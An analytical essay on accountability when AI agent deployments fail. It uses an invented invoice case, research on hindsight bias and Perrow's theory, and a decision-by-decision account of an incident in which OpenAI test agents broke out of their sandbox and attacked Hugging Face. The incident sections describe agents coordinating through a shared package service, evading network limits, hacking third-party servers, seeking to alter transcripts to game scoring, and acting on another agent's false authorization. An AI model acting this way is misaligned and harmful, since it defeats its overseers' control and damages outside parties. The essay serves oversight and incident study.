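# AI agent deployments that fail although no single person erred

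## What it means to say that nobody erred

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, sending messages or paying bills. An agent deployment consists of the agent, its tools and permissions, the software that monitors it, the people who operate it and the organization that runs it, whether for customers or in internal tests. When a deployment does harm, investigators usually look first for a bad decision. In some incidents, they find that several people each approved part of what happened, and that each approval made sense given what that person knew at the time. The organization may then say that nobody erred.

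The claim that nobody erred is sometimes true. It is also convenient, because it leaves an organization with nobody to discipline and may make change seem unnecessary. Judging the claim in a given case requires deciding what counts as an error and setting aside what people learned only afterwards.

### The people who approve the parts

The developer trains the underlying model and sets its default behavior, often without knowing where it will be used. The deployer, the organization that puts the agent to work, connects it to tools and data and decides which actions it may take without asking. Security staff issue its credentials and set baseline restrictions. An evaluator tests it before release or after a change. An on-call responder receives alerts while it runs and can stop it. The user sets the task and may approve individual steps. One person may fill most of these roles in a small firm,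 while each may be a department in a large one, and the developer is usually another company.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides duties in a similar way. Leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, while cybersecurity teams define guardrails and stage mock attacks. Users follow the usage policies and report faults. Contracts cover the duties of outside model developers, agent vendors and hosts of external tools.

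Most of these people's decisions are partial approvals, in which someone permits one part of what the agent does without seeing the whole. This is not wrong in itself, because no large organization could work if everyone had to understand a whole system before approving any part of it.

### An invented invoice

In an invented example, a company uses an agent workflow to process supplier invoices. Under its rules, invoices above $10,000 must go to a director, who checks among other things that the supplier's contract is still in force. Smaller invoices go to a manager, who confirms that the goods arrived and that the price matches the order.

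The finance team adds a component that strips sales tax from the amount, because the company's budgets leave tax out. The purchasing team adds another that applies discounts the supplier has agreed to. Each team tests its own component and gets approval for it. Both components write their result to the same amount field, which the router software reads to pick the approver.

An invoice for $11,000 comes in. The first component subtracts $700 of tax and the second subtracts a $400 discount, so the router receives $9,900 and sends the invoice to the manager instead of the director. The manager confirms that the goods arrived and the price is correct, and approves the invoice. The agent then pays a supplier whose contract has lapsed, a problem the director's check would have caught.

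| Components in use | Amount the router receives | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $11,000 | Director |
| Tax only | $10,300 | Director |
| Discount only | $10,600 | Director |
| Both | $9,900 | Manager |

The invoice exceeds the limit by $1,000. Each reduction is less than $1,000 but together they are more, so neither change alone alters the route. Either team could have tested its own component on this invoice and seen it go to the director.

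Accident researchers have long used the term "system accidents" for harm that comes from parts interacting in ways their designers did not anticipate. Research on AI agents' permissions has produced similar ideas. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines a class of violations in which every action passes a check against what the acting agent knows, but the sequence breaks one of the organization's rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes individually permitted actions that violate a policy covering the whole sequence.

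### When a decision counts as an error

A workable standard is local reasonableness, under which a decision is not an error if a competent person with the same information and duties would have made it. Hospitals use a similar standard when a review of a patient safety incident raises concerns about an individual. Managers using NHS England's *Being fair tool* start with a substitution test, asking whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, they continue the review of the system.

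The standard is easy to confuse with local rationality, a principle from safety research. EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a guide from the European air traffic organization, says people do "things that make sense to them" given their goals, their understanding of the situation and their focus of attention. This principle explains how behaviour comes about, and it covers bad decisions as well as good ones. Woods and Cook state explicitly in *Perspectives on Human Error* that conduct can be rational from the person's own point of view and still be erroneous. A manager who approves invoices unread because none has ever caused trouble is doing what makes sense to them, but a competent manager might not do the same.

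The definition includes duties because not knowing something is sometimes itself an error. If the manager's job had included looking up the contract, not knowing that it had lapsed would be no excuse. The standard also has a weakness, because people are judged against their actual peers. If a whole profession has gradually let a practice slip, a competent peer would have done the same bad thing, so by this standard nobody erred.

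### What knowing the outcome does to the judgment

Anyone who reviews the invoice case already knows that the contract had lapsed. Two well-known biases follow from that kind of knowledge.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) had students in Jerusalem read a short passage about the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Twenty students who did not learn the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Another twenty, whose passage included an added sentence saying that the British had won, put it at 57.2%. The effect also appeared when the added sentence was false. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Across six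 runs of the experiment, covering four events, participants rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Being told the outcome also changed how the students judged the evidence. In a second run with the same passage, students told that the British had won rated the relevance of one detail, that the officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, at 5.78 out of 7. Those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An investigator reading the invoice workflow's change log is in much the same position. The line about the shared amount field stands out now, but before the payment it was one of hundreds.

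It remains unclear how strong the effect is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025.

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when the person judging knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports an experiment in which 20 students rated a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the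 man died, although the choice and the stated odds were the same in both versions.

This finding has held up better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Agreement that most people in that situation would have chosen the operation was 4.03 out of 5 after success and 3.71 after failure. The gap is small, and the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. Still, it matters because local reasonableness depends on what competent peers would have done, and people who know about the harm will tend to underestimate how many would have done the same. One remedy is to ask peers about the decision without telling them how it ended.

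As an exception, Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. This matters for companies that investigate themselves. A deployer that keeps its records closed has little reason to complain if outsiders infer bad decisions from a bad result.

### Four questions for a case

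Four questions help to test a claim that nobody erred:

- Did anyone break a rule?
- Would a competent peer have acted the same way?
- Would changing one decision have prevented the harm?
- Had anyone the task of looking at the combination?

In the invoice case, the company broke its own policy, which required a director to approve any invoice above $10,000. No director saw this one. But it is hard to name a person who broke the policy. The manager approved an item that arrived through the proper channel, and the policy did not specify whether "above $10,000" meant before or after tax and discounts.

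The answer to the peer question depends on the details. Suppose the engineer who built the tax component knew that the router read the amount field. A competent engineer would then have tested invoices just over the limit, and an invoice for $10,500 with about $670 of tax would have gone to the manager even without a discount. If nobody had told the engineer what else read that field, skipping that test looks much more ordinary. The verdict on one approval can depend on a single piece of information, and people remember such information differently after an accident.

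Changing any one of several decisions would have prevented this payment. If the tax component or the discount had been left out, or the router had read the original total, the invoice would have gone to the director. Woods and Cook summarize the research on disasters in complex systems as finding many small factors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. A decision can therefore be necessary to the harm without being a mistake. With different amounts, changing one decision might not have prevented the payment. If the tax had been $1,100 and the discount $1,200, either one alone would have brought the amount below the limit, so removing only one would have changed nothing.

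The question about the combination stands apart because the usual tools leave it out. NHS England's *Scenarios to support training in using a just culture guide* (2022), training material for an earlier NHS guide, reminds reviewers to consider one action by one staff member at a time. That is fair to a nurse, but in the invoice case a reviewer could clear the finance engineer, the purchasing engineer and the manager in turn without ever considering the field that the two components shared.

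### Assuming that everybody did everything right

One response is to stop looking for the error. In *What if everybody did everything right?*, a short essay on software incidents, Hochstein (2024) observes that people who ask what went wrong have already assumed that a bad action caused the bad outcome. Hochstein proposes asking instead how the incident could have happened if everybody involved made the best possible decision, given their information, constraints and incentives.

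Applied to the invoice, this raises questions that a search for blame would probably miss. Why did both teams write to the same field? Could the finance engineer have found out which programs read it? How hard would it have been for either team to ask for a new one? The answers lead fairly directly to a repair, such as having the router read the original total. A search for blame would more likely have stopped at the manager. Woods and Cook describe how such searches tend to end at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently.

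Hochstein presents the idea that "everybody did everything right" as a lens, says that no experiment could test it, and prefers it on the basis of personal experience. Reviewers who use this lens assume from the start that nobody erred, so their review cannot establish it as a finding.

An obvious objection is that whoever left the combination without an owner did err. Someone at the company allowed two teams to alter a number that a financial control depended on, and gave nobody the job of checking that the control still worked. On this view, investigators who find no error have looked only at the people near the payment and not at those who designed the work. Published guidance gives the objection some force, because a deployer can hardly claim that the problem was unheard of. IMDA warns that several agents working together can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone cannot predict.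 It also warns that a change to one agent can cascade through connected workflows, and recommends clear triggers for a change review. The first version of that guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), already noted that accountability becomes diffuse when different actors handle different parts of an agent's life, and advised organizations to define who is responsible for what.

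But the person who left the gap should be judged by the same standard as everyone else. The test is whether a competent finance chief, knowing what this one knew, would have appointed an owner for the combination. A workflow with 20 components has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and nobody could examine them all. A title such as "owner" is also weak evidence that someone was responsible for the combination. In one of IMDA's examples, a report-drafting tool at the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the application, which is not quite the same as being assigned to test how its parts interact.

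The reply is that nobody needed to examine a million combinations. It would have been enough to send a few test invoices above $10,000 through the finished workflow after each change and see who received them. Hindsight is part of why it seems that any competent finance chief would have ordered this test, which takes minutes. The example doesn't give enough detail to settle whether the finance chief erred. If the finance chief had turned down a request for such a test, that was an error. If the two components went live in the same week, from teams that did not know of each other, it is much harder to say whether anyone erred. Whether anyone deserves blame is a further question.

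## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. But OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem three times in the previous six weeks, and each time the work either continued or soon resumed.

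Nearly everything known about the human decisions comes from two documents that OpenAI published on the same day in August 2026: the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's response was outside its scope.

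OpenAI identifies its people only by function, for example as "an internal team", and rarely gives their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Without that reasoning, it is much harder to judge whether their decisions were locally reasonable.

### The test and its sandbox

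The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. It left out the safeguards that come with its public products to measure the most its models could do. It also ran the tasks without reasoning monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct.

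Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. The service fetched software from the internet so that the agents would not need internet access themselves. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, with no way of communicating.

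Most of these choices are easy to defend individually. A test of maximum ability makes little sense with the safeguards on, and a package service is safer than an open connection. Together, though, they left only one piece of shared software between the internet and many agents that were unusually good at finding security holes.

### May: a shared credential and impossible tasks

OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for the package service. It has not said who chose this. It explains in general terms that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. A shared credential is convenient when every user only downloads the same packages, but this one also let any agent leave a file where other agents could find it.

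OpenAI set the impossible tasks by accident. In May it was training new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but reports that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

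On May 12 another agent needed a database file it did not have, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not need a security flaw to do this, because the shared credential was enough.

An agent would have had little reason to look for help if it could finish its task, and it would have found it harder to ask for help if it had a private area in the package service. The people who set up the credential may well have worked on a different team from those who assembled the training tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either group knew what the other's choice would lead to.

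### Late May: a team sees the messages

By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package service, partly by using tips from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed, the two behaviors that would matter in July.

OpenAI has not said which team this was, how the team interpreted the sighting, or whom it told. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the board.

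The staff may have had innocent reasons for not raising an alarm. A note asking for a missing file looks harmless, and they may have been used to agents misbehaving. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them. If escapes were that familiar, one more might not have seemed alarming, though comparing the staff's response with that of their peers would then be of limited use.

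OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". "Should have" comes close to admitting an error, whereas "could have" is a statement about cause and effect. OpenAI adds "with the benefit of hindsight" in both places.

Training continued after the sighting. Willison's timeline, drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to June 11, about 16 days later. The model had access to the service where earlier agents had left their messages. Whoever started that run may not have heard about the messages.

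The training also rewarded some of the wrong behavior, although no employee chose this outcome. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as training progressed, and had increasingly shared data with each other without permission. In some cases the probing had earned a reward.

### June 27: on-call staff let the evaluation run

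On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

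These responders knew a good deal, but apparently not that agents had taken control of the service, since OpenAI describes staff finding evidence of that only on July 5. It is also unclear whether they had heard about the sighting in May. OpenAI does not say who received their advice or who made the final decision.

In their defense, a hacking test is expected to produce suspicious traffic, and a security responder who traces such traffic to an authorized test can usually close the case. The activity also seemed to be confined to the research network.

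But the test was supposed to take place inside the sandbox, between one agent and one target. The responders had established that agents were exchanging messages, which meant they were no longer isolated, and that they were using a shared service to reach other machines, which meant they had found a way around the boundary. A competent peer would at least have asked the people running the evaluation whether they expected this, and it is hard to see how the answer could have been yes. The advice looks like a mistake, unless there was more to it than OpenAI has disclosed.

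### July 4 to 7: outage, repair and restart

The agents' heavy use of the package service made it unavailable late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and responders opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorized user account and other changes showing that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

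A rebuilt service was online by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened, according to OpenAI's timeline. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and the responders had blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

This was a fast and competent security repair. It cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders in charge did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

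Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, and the only reason it gives is that the repairs were in place. Whoever approved it presumably did not know that agents had been cooperating since May, or that the package service had another serious, undiscovered flaw. They may also not have considered that the research model had been trained while the message board existed. Rebuilding the service erased the messages but did not change the model. OpenAI now believes this training had made agents more likely to think of using the service in this way.

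After a break-in, responders normally close the hole and restore the service, but the intruder is usually gone by then. Here the intruders were the agents under test, and the restart let them back in. The responders had revoked the agents' credentials and restricted their requests, so they evidently understood that agents were involved. Someone could have asked whether the agents would try again, even without knowing about the message board.

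OpenAI's table of events lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them before the restart. Someone who had seen them could have taken them as proof that the repair worked or as a warning that the behavior had not stopped.

### July 8 to 13: the breach

By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in the package service. That afternoon they set up a new message board using a new method.

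According to the investigation by Wijk and colleagues for METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers had included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

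Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Some looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

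On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Some agents refused to take part. Others hesitated, then found something to treat as permission. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. No human had approved anything, and the agent that posted the message had no authority to give approval.

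OpenAI's staff made no decisions about the attack while it was under way because, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, the company was not aware of it.

### July 16 to 20: detection

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The question was sensible for anyone who did not know about the agents, though it looks absurd in hindsight. Someone who knew that agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May might have asked a different question. OpenAI reports the May events in its findings but does not say whether anyone knew of them in July.

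On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. A separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, had triggered the alert. OpenAI states that this attack played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the company discovered the breach more or less by accident, six days after it had ended.

Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC. In the preceding five and a half hours, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

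The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. The July 5 alert fell during the Independence Day holiday, and the July 19 alert came at about five in the morning in San Francisco. OpenAI has not named the timing as a factor, but it may help explain why so much depended on the people on call.

### The four questions

**Did anyone break a rule?** The agents did, by using the internet when OpenAI had disallowed it. OpenAI has not reported that any employee broke a rule, which may be because there were few rules to break. The company had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it began adding a protocol for misalignment (behavior at odds with the developer's intentions) only after the incident. If no rule required the on-call staff to stop the run on June 27, they could not have broken one.

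The table gives tentative answers about peers and about what a different choice would have changed.

| Decision | Would a competent peer have done the same? | Would a different choice have prevented the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving agents a shared credential | Probably, before May | Uncertain, as agents built the July message board without it |
| Keeping tasks that no model had solved | Uncertain | Quite possibly |
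| Not getting word to security leaders in late May | Unknown without the team's reasons | Quite possibly, if the leaders had acted |
| Letting the run continue on June 27 | Doubtful | Not by itself, as the agents in the breach came from later runs |
| Repairing the package service on July 5–6 | Yes | Only by removing the service, as OpenAI later did |
| Restarting the tests on July 7 | Doubtful | Yes, for as long as the tests stayed off |
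| Running the tests without reasoning monitors | Doubtful | Probably, if staff had acted on the alerts |
| Asking Hugging Face only about OpenAI's data on July 17 | Probably | No, the breach was over |

The advice on June 27 looks like the worst decision, but reversing it might have achieved little. Stopping one run would have left the package service, the research model and the plan for later tests unchanged, so it would have helped only if it had led someone to investigate further. The restart is easier to excuse because the people responsible may have known less, but the July tests would not have taken place without it.

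OpenAI names no one whose task was to look at the combination. The team in May was presumably watching its own research, the responders in June were handling an alert, and those in July were repairing a service. The restart came closest to a decision about the whole, because whoever made it had to judge whether the tests could safely continue. That person needed to know what research staff had seen in May and what the on-call staff had found in June. As far as OpenAI's account shows, it had no procedure that would have brought those facts together.

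### Partial views or a plain error

OpenAI's late-May sighting of models escaping arose in research training, and the decision to let an evaluation run came a month later. Different people may have been involved, and nobody has shown that they knew of each other's findings. Press reports nevertheless tended to treat OpenAI as a single observer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run.

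Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, builds an explanation on this point. The agents' activity appeared as odd model behavior to a researcher reading a transcript, as suspicious network traffic to a security system, and as a service fault to an infrastructure operator. Each description suggested its own remedy, but none suggested reconsidering the evaluation. Singh warns that repairing a service can then become enough reason to continue, and compares this with the repeated judgments that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

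OpenAI's later statements fit this account. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running page of updates, OpenAI writes that it at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and only later traced the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Singh's explanation fits the repair on July 5–6 well, when the leaders lacked an important fact. It fits June 27 less well, because the on-call staff had seen both the message board and the movement through the network and had correctly connected them to the evaluation. They knew most of what was happening and still advised against stopping. Singh does not claim that nobody erred, and calls for scrutiny of how staff interpreted the warnings and why they went ahead.

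The opposing, simpler explanation is that OpenAI made a plain error by running these tests without reasoning monitors. It already used such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these agents, which were good at hacking and had fewer safeguards than usual. The agents often described what they were doing in plain words, and one wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

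That estimate concerns the monitoring OpenAI had in place in August, and OpenAI says that, for its review, it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. The estimate therefore does not establish what the monitors available in early July would have caught. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff who received an alert let the run continue.

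These doubts about how much the monitors would have helped do not explain why OpenAI left them off, and a later disclosure makes the omission harder to defend. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said that no additional security protocols followed.

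The executives seem to have responded much like a finance chief who turns down a request to test the invoice workflow. They had been told about the gap, and their stated reason was the schedule rather than the risk. The newspaper saw the messages, but it has not shown that the warning covered ExploitGym or the research model in particular. The executives may also have had technical reasons that the article leaves out. Marcus's conclusion that OpenAI should replace its management goes well beyond this evidence.

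In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. This suggests a long-standing weakness but reveals little about any decision in 2026. California sued OpenAI that month, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

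On the present evidence, it is believable that nobody erred in the repair or in much of what happened in May. That is hard to believe about the advice on June 27, and harder still about the decision to leave the tests unmonitored after employees had complained.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's technical measures include stricter isolation, tighter limits on network access and tools that can halt a whole class of evaluations at once. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning training and on all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Other promises concern who must act on a warning and when.

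The first is a list of escalation triggers, which are behaviors that staff must report, graded by severity. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The team had seen both by late May. With such a list, it would not have had to decide whether a few odd notes were worth reporting, although someone would still have had to recognize them as coordination.

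The second is a 30-minute rule for the most severe monitoring alerts, which page staff at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

Under the new rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the evaluation continue on June 27, when they let it run because they saw no need to stop it. On July 19, a pause after 30 minutes would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But OpenAI has tied the rule to its reasoning monitors, and the alerts on both dates came from a security tool. A responder could also repeat the June mistake by treating real hacking as a false positive because it came from a hacking test.

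OpenAI's third promise is to clarify decision rights, meaning who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Clear authority would have mattered most on July 7, but the person approving the restart would still have needed to be told about the message board.

Singh asks OpenAI to do more by requiring its safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff before work resumes, and by letting that team withhold approval even when the broken service is working again. Singh also wants the company to record the evidence and reasons for every restart. OpenAI did not say in its August report who could approve a restart, and it did not promise to record the reasons.

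## Accidents that come from interaction

Singh's account of the OpenAI breach, in which each team saw and repaired a different fault, has old precedents in the study of industrial accidents. The best-known theorist in that field is the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow came to believe that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, and he called these accidents "system accidents" or "normal accidents".

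### Perrow's theory

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, 1999) distinguishes system accidents from the much more common component failure accidents. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and the consequences follow a path that engineers can understand, as when a dam gives way. In a system accident, two or more failures, which may each be trivial, interact in a way nobody expected. "Normal" describes the kind of system, not how often accidents happen, and Perrow compares this to dying, which is normal but happens to each person only once.

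Two properties make a system prone to such accidents, and the first is interactive complexity. Interactions are linear when they follow the planned sequence of production, as on an assembly line, and complex when parts affect each other outside that sequence in unplanned or invisible ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more complex interactions than an assembly line. So does any system in which one part serves several others or operators rely on indirect measurements. Complexity is a matter of degree, and Perrow stresses that most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

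The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system the process can't wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and backups work only if somebody designed them in advance. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can delay, reorder or improvise. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have the dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling.

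Systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions are also hard to manage, as Perrow explains in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organization can see the whole system. Complex interactions call for local control, because only the operators close to a small failure can work out what is happening. An organization can hardly have both at once. Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign such systems, even if that made them somewhat less efficient, and thought that society should abandon or sharply scale back those that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident.

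### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, in a part of the plant that contained no nuclear material. Perhaps a cupful of water had leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified water for the steam generators. According to *Book Review*, an Ohio University course page on Perrow's book, the leak probably caused a false signal that stopped the main feedwater pumps. Without fresh water, the steam generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine shut down automatically, as did the reactor within seconds.

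The emergency pumps started, as they should have, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and had probably forgotten to reopen them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights indicating that the valves were closed, and eight minutes passed before an operator noticed.

Meanwhile, rising pressure had opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

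Perrow's four failures are the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and Perrow thinks the operators would have easily handled any one of them alone.

Two minutes in, high-pressure pumps began forcing extra water into the reactor, and the operators soon cut the flow back. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was high and rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water out of the core. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, since a full one can't absorb shocks. They therefore starved the core of water while believing it had too much. The heat of the pipe below the relief valve might have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot. More than half the core melted. Very little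 radiation escaped, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on health.

The presidential commission blamed the operators most. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Cutting back the water was recognizable as an error only once people understood what was happening in the core.

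Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an earlier warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the water. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo asking the company to warn its customers. The memo moved slowly up through engineering and then stalled in customer service. When a colleague asked about it at a water cooler, the manager replied that there was no problem, and the colleague was unsure which of two possible problems the manager meant. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident.

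Perrow insists that everyone at Babcock & Wilcox did what they were supposed to do, and that the memo's low priority looks wrong only in retrospect. The tightly coupled plant was part of a loosely coupled industry, and loose coupling "muffles warnings". OpenAI had the same mixture of tight and loose coupling, and what a team saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the repair in July.

Three Mile Island is a weaker example of an accident without error than its reputation suggests. The same type of relief valve had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. An operator testified that the plant's log of locked valves was sometimes out of date. Perrow later wrote that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow's theory is consistent with this, because it holds that the plant's design would eventually have led to an accident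 even if they had tried. But one accident at a carelessly run plant can't establish that.

### From power plants to AI agents

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, applied Perrow's framework to AI in 2018. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argued that AI systems were already highly complex, that they would become tightly coupled as algorithms began to interact directly, and that a normal accident was only a matter of time. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a commentary on their paper, described this coupling as beginning when OpenAI let outside services plug into its models.

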